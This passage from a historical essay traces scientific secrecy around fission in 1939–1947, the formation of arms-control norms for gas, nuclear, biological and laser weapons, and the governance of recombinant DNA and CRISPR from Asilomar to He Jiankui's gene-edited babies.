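| Spring 1940 | A bomb needs an amount of uranium-235 that people could realistically separate | No |

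Almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared by October 1939, and any competent physicist could learn from them that a bomb might be possible. Work on how to make one stayed unpublished, and this secrecy came early enough to matter. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Their result turned a vague possibility into a plausible wartime project.

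Groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out independently that a reactor was feasible, so withholding Szilard's paper hid little besides his calculation. According to Smyth's account, the main open questions by June 1940 were whether anyone could produce a chain reaction, separate uranium-235 on a large scale, or obtain sufficiently pure moderators. The last two were problems of industrial production, which knowing the physics would not solve.

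### Did withholding the graphite result mislead Germany?

The boldest claim for the 1940 secrecy is Weart's argument that publishing a measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and the number stayed secret. German physicists later made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Many accounts hold that a German error was decisive. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work, attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to a mistake by the physicist Walther Bothe. Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted that supply.

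Peierls, in a passage quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), held instead that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth tested the story in more detail by translating the German reports and recalculating the results with modern data.

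Carbon's capture cross section measures how likely a carbon nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if this value was no higher than 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the best graphite the Siemens works could supply, and after allowing for impurities he estimated 7.5 for pure carbon, give or take 1. Park and colleagues get about 3.2 for pure carbon and 7.7 for the Siemens graphite. More than half of the absorption in the Siemens graphite therefore came from impurities, chiefly boron, although only about seven atoms per million were boron.

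Bothe had looked for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Nobody fully understood how until the 1950s. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was equally puzzled by the result.

In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron without needing Fermi's measurement. A German army review of February 1942 mentioned the boron but still rejected carbon, on the ground that purer material was "practically impossible" to produce. Germany was short of good coke, the raw material for graphite, and its steelworks needed what it had. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement.

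The American success also depended on an unusually pure petroleum coke from the Kendall oil company in Pennsylvania. Fermi's 1940 value for carbon's neutron absorption was 3.0, close to the true value, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through errors that happened to cancel out, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. In early 1941 Szilard thought beryllium or heavy water more promising than graphite. In May 1942 a test with graphite made from the Kendall coke gave *k* = 0.995, just short of a chain reaction. The government then took over the production of the country's largest graphite maker, which ran its furnaces hotter and had its workers' clothes washed in soap without boron. Fermi's reactor started on 2 December.

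Publishing the low American value for neutron absorption in carbon in 1940 might still have led the Germans to doubt their own figure, and perhaps to look for purer carbon a year earlier. But Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in their project, had already predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, so the idea was not new to them. The claim that secrecy misled Germany is weak, because the shortage of pure material would have remained. A review of the leading history of the German project, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, mentions other troubles, including poor coordination, low priority, infighting and Allied attacks.

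### From voluntary to state secrecy

In December 1941 the US government decided to expand its uranium work, which became the Manhattan Project the following year. Breit's committee never formally closed during the war, but it soon had little to do because most physicists had gone into war work and stopped submitting papers. People with access to secrets could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for passing them to the press. Press censorship was still voluntary, and from June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy at all. Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed that those physicists were doing secret war work.

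Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report. It satisfied some of the public's curiosity and showed project scientists what they could safely discuss. Smyth said little about the chemistry of plutonium and was deliberately vague about how a bomb worked.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to see how much outsiders could work out about the atomic bomb. None had worked on the bomb or was an expert in the subject. In the autumn of 1945 they gave one another seminars based on the Smyth Report and the prewar literature, and wrote them up as a book. One chapter proposed squeezing the bomb's core inward from all sides to produce a runaway chain reaction. This was implosion, the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, and it was so secret that officials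 avoided the word. The group's leader told an official who asked where they had found it that it was in Webster's dictionary.

The authors had voluntarily shown the manuscript to the War Department, but officials could not mark the dangerous passages without confirming that the guesses in them were right. The director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, advised the officials to say nothing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on cutting the section on bomb design, and the authors gave way. The book did not appear until late 1948, when it was out of date, and hardly anyone noticed it.

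Congress had meanwhile written secrecy into law. President Truman had asked for legislation in October 1945, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took effect in January 1947. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power, unless the government had declassified it. The penalties included death. Many readers took "all" to include ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves, which would make a fact about nature secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The Act therefore seemed to reach further than Breit's arrangement, which had relied on authors' goodwill, or patent secrecy orders, which apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent.

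Nobody knows whether the Act can do that. In 1979 the government won a temporary ban on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb that an activist had pieced together from available sources. The appeal judges were sceptical, and the government dropped the case before they ruled. The Act also didn't keep implosion secret for long, since the Soviet Union had mastered the technique before American officials declassified it in 1951.

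### How much of the time had passed

| Safeguard | Time to arrange | Months after the discovery of fission | Share of the 79 months to the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent | about 6 months from idea to first filing | already in place | – |
| Agreement with Paris | 2 months, without success | 4 | 5% |
| Reference Committee | about 2 months | 18 | 23% |
| Press censorship of atomic topics | – | 54 | 68% |
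| Atomic Energy Act | 15 months from Truman's request | 96 | 17 months after the test |

Noticing the danger took almost no time, because Szilard had foreseen it. Setting up Breit's committee took about two months. American physicists took much longer to accept that they should censor themselves. They did so in the spring of 1940, fourteen months after the letter to Joliot, and it took a war in Europe to persuade them.

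A secrecy agreement has to be in place before somebody publishes the next important result, which can happen long before a weapon is ready. Scientists agreed on secrecy 18 months into the 79 between the discovery of fission and the bomb. That was too late for the number of neutrons per fission, which was published on 22 April 1939, four months after the discovery, before Szilard could secure an agreement. Breit was in time to keep plutonium and the small size of a bomb secret only because nobody had worked them out until 1940.

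The rest of the gap was mostly engineering. The project took 43 months from the decision of December 1941 to the test, less than any of Lynn's averages for bringing an ordinary industrial innovation to market, and cost about two billion dollars. Bohr came close to predicting the scale of the effort in April 1939, when he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question because separating the uranium "would take the entire efforts of a country".

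## Norms and treaties on weapons, 1899 to 1997

After Hiroshima, secrecy could at most slow down other countries that wanted a bomb, so preventing another attack would require governments that had the weapon or could build it to choose not to use it. States had been trying to agree on such restraint since at least 1868, when a group of them renounced explosive bullets. In 1899 they banned poison-gas shells, which did not yet exist. One view is that norms form only after decades of experience with a weapon. If so, a discovery that reaches harmful use within months will arrive long before any norm against it. The rival view is that norms need a shock or an early ban, and that time alone does little.

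### How a norm forms

Political scientists often divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, began such a campaign after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and those who treat them. In the second stage, a cascade, states adopt the norm quickly because others have done so and they care about their standing. Cascades have rarely begun before about a third of the world's states accepted the norm, and when the norm concerns a weapon, it matters whether those states include the ones that make it. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer argue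 about it.

These stages have varied widely in length. Campaigners for women's suffrage took 82 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Internalisation is harder to date, because its main sign is that nobody discusses the question any more.

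Governments can also sign a ban before many people believe in it, so a treaty's date may not reliably show when the norm took hold. In three of the four cases below, states agreed on a restriction before anyone had used the weapon on a large scale.

| Weapon | First agreed restriction | First large-scale use | Later agreements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1899 | 1915 | Ban on use, 1925; ban on possession, in force 1997 | Armies largely avoided it in battle in the Second World War; several later violations |
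| Nuclear weapons | None before use | 1945 | Baruch Plan failed, 1946; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No use in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | About 1940, by Japan in China | Ban on possession, 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | None | – | The ban has largely held |

### Poison gas

Delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague in 1899 and agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The American delegate, Admiral Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove such shells were inhumane. According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, the other delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

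The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* had two gaps. It ceased to bind once a country that had not agreed to it joined the war, and it covered only projectiles. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the enemy. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call the omission of canisters a loophole. But it was a weak legal defence because, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* points out, the same conference had also banned poison and poisoned weapons in general.

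The 1899 ban met the timing condition, since it was in place almost sixteen years before the first large gas attack, but it failed anyway. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war.

The old ban proved more useful after the war. People were afraid that aircraft would drop gas on cities. The chemical industry, which wanted tariffs, and army gas departments, which wanted to survive, had made the fear worse by exaggerating what the new weapons could do. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed an absolute ban on its first use. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating the promise of 1899. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of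 1925, which banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war.

Price and Tannenwald think states would probably not have reached agreement in the 1920s without the 1899 declaration. Nobody can test this, but the delegates' reasons support it.

The Protocol did not forbid anyone to make or keep gas, and several powers declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. But the way governments defended its use had changed. In 1915 the Germans had said gas was no crueller than artillery, and an American senator later opposed the Protocol by arguing that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Italy and Iraq did not try this argument. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war, when it said it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory.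 Governments usually stop defending a practice openly before they all stop doing it, so this change in their arguments is better evidence than a count of violations that they had internalised the norm.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the earlier ban on use to production and possession, and gave an international organisation strong powers of inspection, according to the Hoover Institution. It came into force in 1997, 72 years after the ban on use and 98 years after the first declaration. Syria's government has since used gas against its own people.

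### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control the atomic bomb began in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Despite the early start, the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year because neither government trusted the other enough to go first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

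A norm against using nuclear weapons developed without any such agreement. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. This belief barely existed in 1945, when about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Second World War had left two precedents. Bombers had destroyed whole cities, which made the atomic bomb look like a larger version of an ordinary weapon. But armies had not used their gas on the battlefield, which suggested that a country could own a weapon and still regard it as unusable.

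Tannenwald traces how a taboo against using nuclear weapons slowly took hold. President Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands, and in 1948 a United Nations commission put nuclear, chemical and biological arms into a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". About 500 million people signed a 1950 petition against the bomb. The petition was partly a Soviet manoeuvre against a weapon in which the United States led, but the signers' fear was real. Eisenhower's government resisted the taboo and hoped that people would come to see small nuclear weapons as conventional. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts that it also seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. According to Tannenwald, the taboo emerged between 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then spread into law, policy and habit over the following decades.

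These years mattered because leaders went through repeated crises without using the bomb, and people came to expect that it would not be used. Tannenwald also credits the slow spread of the weapon, which was hard to build. If a dozen governments had acquired bombs by 1950, at least one might have used them before the taboo had formed. Chance also played a part, and Tannenwald thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

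The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number of nuclear powers small. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and every other member promises not to acquire any. It does not ban the use of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, including their development and storage, but it had no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme, partly because it thought germs had little use on a battlefield.

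The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989 and revealed its scale, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

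The lies suggest that Soviet leaders knew others would condemn the programme, so the norm affected what they said, but it did not stop them from building the weapons. Inspection would have been difficult in any case. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as War on the Rocks notes. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention but failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defences.

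### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. At first most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held meetings of experts and, in 1994, published a pamphlet that compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes went on sale, which made the danger more believable. The United States cancelled its research programme and supported a ban with an exception for accidental injuries. States adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 parties as of July 2024.

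The campaign took nine years, and no army had yet used the weapon in battle. Armies also gave up little under the ban. Scharre and Lamberth point out that it still allows lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy, which is often just as useful.

### Time, shock and early bans

The norm against blinding lasers is a clear counterexample to the claim that a norm needs decades of experience with the weapon. Aerial bombing shows that experience can even weaken a norm. The conference of 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Aircraft improved, and in 1907 several major powers no longer wanted to renew the ban. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the 1940s air forces were burning whole cities. The 1899 conference had also restricted gas weapons, and armies held back their gas in the 1940s even while their bombers attacked civilians.

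Hiroshima is evidence against the claim that a shock is enough to create a taboo. If it were, a taboo on nuclear weapons should have followed within a year or two, but most Americans approved of the attack and the taboo took about seventeen years to emerge. Campaigners had to persuade people that the bomb was a different kind of weapon. An early ban isn't enough either, since the gas attacks of 1915 took place despite one.

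The rival claim still fits the four cases better, with one amendment. An early ban gives later campaigners something to return to when a shock comes, and the years after the shock help if governments could have used the weapon then and did not. The BackStory radio programme *Segment from Rules of Engagement* reports a similar view from the political scientist Richard Price, who thinks the rule against gas grew stronger the longer armies went without using gas. Four cases are too few to prove this, and these four are among the best known.

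A history of refusals to use a weapon takes more than a few months to build. The quickest way to get a norm against a new weapon is probably to extend an old norm to cover it, as campaigners did when they likened gas to poison and lasers to gas. This works only if the new weapon resembles something that people already condemn.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics by power and self-interest, reply that states give up the weapons they don't need. Much of the record fits this view. States accepted the gas ban of 1899 when they thought it unimportant, and the laser ban when they had a substitute. The nuclear powers have kept the weapon they value most. Scharre and Lamberth, who think arms control can work, also rank a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to control it. For nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott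 Sagan prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders keep up out of prudence because they worry about the precedent they would set by breaking it.

But many soldiers thought gas useful. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* quotes the inventor of a British gas weapon, who calculated that it could kill Germans for sixteen shillings each. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and that the United States did not use it even though Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas. The United States also did not use its nuclear weapons during the years when it had a near-monopoly on them.

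Fear of retaliation also mattered. Scharre and Lamberth note that Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas but never used it against powers that could reply in kind. Italy, Iraq and Syria also used gas against victims who had little or no means of retaliating with it. Price and Tannenwald accept that mutual warnings helped to prevent gas warfare in the Second World War, but they ask why governments dreaded gas more than firebombs, which they used freely. They add that armies were unprepared for gas partly because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. If that is right, the norm itself had made gas less useful. The realist account is good at predicting which bans states will sign, but it doesn't explain as well why they chose not to use gas where it would have helped them.

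### What an early ban needs

Scharre and Lamberth compare many attempts at arms control, and their findings suggest what a ban needs if it is to come before the weapon:

- **A weapon that people can name.** "No gas" is a rule that a soldier can follow and an enemy can check. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime.
- **Few makers.** The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on complicated limits to their missiles, partly because only two governments had to consent.
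- **Low military value, or a good substitute.** Governments are also more willing to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it.
- **Some way to see whether others comply.** This can be formal inspection, but satellites or ordinary observation are sometimes enough.

The wording of a ban should also still apply when the technology changes. The laser ban covers any laser weapon designed to blind people permanently, however it is built. The gas declaration covered only projectiles, so it did not apply to gas released from cylinders.

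A general research capability seldom meets these conditions. It has no single use to forbid, many people have it, and both armies and civilians value it highly. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two properties that decide how hard a technology is to control: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy. Biology is hard to control on both counts, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant and inspections may expose valuable trade secrets. Scharre and Lamberth similarly compare a ban on all military uses of artificial intelligence to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to use industry in war. States at that time did succeed in banning a few particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets.

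A ban on a product can still apply when the research behind it changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including compounds nobody had thought of in 1993. The new molecules that the drug-discovery software proposed would therefore be illegal as weapons without a new treaty, though inspectors would still have to find out that somebody was making them.

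## Genetic engineering, 1973 to 2025: a pause and a broken norm

In 1973 biologists learned to copy genes from one species inside another. They stopped some of their experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, whereas the physicists of 1940 had continued theirs and withheld the results. The first medicine made this way reached patients in 1982, after most of the biologists' rules had been relaxed. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible, for the time being, to make babies from gene-edited embryos. Less than three years later, a researcher in China announced that he had done so.

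### Joining DNA from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from different sources. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that they begin with a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. A common vector is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. An enzyme cuts the ring and leaves "sticky" ends, and fragments of foreign DNA with matching ends attach to them. A second enzyme seals the joins. Researchers then put the enlarged ring into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

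Biologists began to worry about genetic engineering before anyone had made it work. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn.

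*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what Mertz did next. In 1972 she and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI cut DNA to leave ends that joined very easily, which made recombinant DNA much simpler to produce. She used it to build molecules containing SV40 genes. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she said she had destroyed them in a steam steriliser.

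Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the same enzyme on bacterial genes, and in March 1973 they had recombinant plasmids multiplying in *E. coli*. Times in the table are counted from that month.

| Date | Event | Months since March 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | Scientists at a Gordon Conference ask for a study of the hazards | 3 |
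| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium | 16 |
| October 1974 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets up an advisory committee | 19 |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference | 23 |
| June 1976 | NIH Guidelines | 39 |
| January 1979 | First full revision takes effect | 70 |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts most work with the usual laboratory strain | 100 |
| April 1982 | NIH issues much looser Guidelines | 109 |
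| October 1982 | The United States approves recombinant insulin | 115 |

Boyer described the new results at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, one of a series of informal scientific meetings held in New England, and two researchers asked the chairs to make time to discuss the dangers. The participants took about half an hour on the last morning to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975. The Academy asked Berg to lead a study, and he gathered a few colleagues for a single day in April 1974.

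Their report came out that July with eleven signatures. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. It also asked NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international conference. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no scientists in any discipline had previously adopted a voluntary moratorium on experiments in a new field.

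About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The NIH committee then spent the rest of the year turning their recommendations into detailed rules. Most of the letters criticizing the July 1975 draft said it was too lax, and others said it was too strict, according to NIH's *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA*. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item.

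### Matching containment to risk

Nobody at Asilomar knew how dangerous the experiments were. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They proposed matching each experiment's containment to its estimated risk, starting with strict requirements and revising them as evidence came in.

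The NIH Guidelines applied this idea with two scales. The first described the laboratory. P1 required ordinary good practice, P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep germs from drifting out, and P4 required an isolated building or suite designed for the most dangerous microbes. The second scale described the organism. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in a healthy gut. An EK2 strain had been weakened so that no more than one in 100 million cells would preserve the vector's genes outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.

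Each experiment needed a level from both scales, so that one barrier would still be there if the other failed. The strictest levels applied to DNA from our closest relatives, because it was the likeliest to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. These were the main requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a random mixture of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
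|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

A researcher who had purified a single harmless fragment to 99% could go down one step on either scale. A purified bird gene, for example, needed P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. In January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so shotgun work with human DNA was possible only in the few P4 laboratories. The Guidelines banned some experiments, including cloning genes for highly potent toxins and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment.

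### How new evidence loosened the rules

Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Guidelines needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them with too little help from infectious disease specialists, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ.

Experiments soon supported the specialists. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. An opponent of the research had sued to stop the study, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. Biologists also discovered that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that a cell must edit out before it can make the protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random animal gene was unlikely to do anything in *E. coli*.

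NIH was slow to act on what it learned. It promised in the Guidelines to revise them often but gave no procedure for doing so. Work on a new version began in January 1977 and took two years, during which officials held public hearings and government lawyers examined the draft. The new version, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and set a procedure for changing the rules.

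The committee then moved quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the Guidelines. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

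In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters served on the committee, so he was hardly neutral, but his estimate fits the record. NIH left its first rules practically unchanged for thirty months, mostly because it had no procedure for revising them. Strict rules adopted before the risks are understood delay research much less if the rule-makers also decide in advance how to relax them.

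### Why the pause held

The pause covered only two types of experiment and lasted only seven months, from July 1974 until the Asilomar conference. Scientists then worked under the voluntary Asilomar recommendations for sixteen months, but Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 these were "losing their hold". He published the Guidelines before finishing an environmental study that the law arguably required, because he thought waiting was riskier.

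Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most of the people who ran them knew one another. Boyer's group was a major source of EcoRI, Cohen's supplied the plasmid, and both men signed the call for a moratorium. The techniques still took skill, although Mertz's discovery was making them easier every month. Laboratory workers also had a personal reason for caution, since they would be the first to catch an escaped germ.

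Funding mattered more once the Guidelines were out. As Walters points out, the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research, largely through NIH and the National Science Foundation, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. The Guidelines did not bind private companies, but most complied anyway, while members of Congress were proposing much harsher controls. Members submitted twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, none of which passed. At least one would have stopped the research until its risks had been assessed.

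The moratorium also came early enough that no industry lobbied against it, because at the time of Asilomar the method had no practical application. But in April 1976, two months before the Guidelines appeared, Boyer and an investor founded Genentech, the company that would clone human insulin. If Berg's committee had met three years later, it would have been asking companies to stop work on products that their investors were paying for.

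Insulin still took a long time to reach patients. Genentech's scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in September 1978, five and a half years after the first cloning. The drug company Eli Lilly took four more years to produce it on a large scale, test it in people and get it approved. The regulator's review took only about five months of that. The Guidelines were in place 76 months before approval, so there was time to test them and discard most of them before patients received the product.

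### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the new techniques. The organisers feared that politics and ethics would crowd out the technical discussion of accidents. Yi notes that they considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control the research, but did not.

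The committee returned to weapons only in June 1982, when it decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare because members reasoned that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The secret Soviet weapons programme was by then using genetic engineering to make germs more resistant to antibiotics, and a ban in an American funding rule would not have stopped it. Still, a system designed to prevent accidental escapes does not help much when somebody intends to release an organism. American rules for experiments that others might misuse came decades later.

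The second complaint is about money. Cohen described the method to Stanford's patent office on 24 June 1974, a month before the call for a moratorium appeared with his name on it. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the pause. American law gave inventors a year from publication to apply, and the year was nearly over. The application looked bad, although it did not break the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments. A Stanford official noted a worry that colleagues would ask why the university was seeking a patent while telling others to "go slow". Stanford replied that it could make companies follow the safety rules as a condition of their licences. Nobody had to rely on that promise at first, and the competition that followed gives little reason to think patents made laboratories more careful.

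During the race to clone the insulin gene, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF broke the NIH rules by using a plasmid called pBR322 between January and March 1977, before NIH had certified it. He had heard that it was "approved" and did not realise that certification was a separate step. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for several weeks, and later destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists.

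The plasmid turned out to be safe and became a standard tool, so the violation did no harm, but it showed how little NIH could monitor laboratories from Washington. The Guidelines relied on the researcher in charge to judge the hazard and on a local committee to check the facilities. Nobody inspected day-to-day work.

Genentech complied with the rules by changing the experiment. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so early in 1977 he hired chemists to build the insulin gene from scratch. The strict containment levels existed because natural human DNA might contain something unknown, whereas a synthetic gene has a known sequence. The company in a sense avoided the regulation, but it also removed the hazard the regulation was for. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said the controversy had influenced the change of plan.

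### Gene editing and the 2015 statement

In June 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, could cut DNA at almost any place a researcher chose. The enzyme carries a short piece of RNA, a relative of DNA, and cuts where the DNA matches the RNA's sequence. Earlier tools required a new protein for each target. With this method, known as CRISPR, a laboratory needs only a new piece of RNA, which it can order from a supplier. By early 2013 several groups had edited human cells.

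A change to an embryo ends up in every cell of the child, including eggs or sperm, so it can pass to later generations, while a change to a patient's liver or blood ends with that patient. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Trust in Science* compares the reaction with that of the 1970s, when informal talks also led to a published appeal, which led to a large conference. Some of the same people were involved both times, including Berg and Baltimore, who signed a call for restraint in March 2015. Baltimore also chaired the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington that December.

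The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China sponsored the summit. In their statement, the organisers allowed laboratory research on embryos but called pregnancies from edited embryos "irresponsible" until researchers had settled the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was a broad consensus in society about the proposed use.

On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose father had HIV. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls had little to gain, because clinics could already prevent a father's infection from reaching a child by washing the sperm. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew what other effects they might have. On 28 November he defended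 the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. A third edited child was born in 2019.

### Too little time or too little enforcement?

The summit issued its statement 42 months after the CRISPR paper and 35 months before the announcement, which was early under the timing condition. In 2003, China's health ministry had already barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but its rule carried no criminal penalty.

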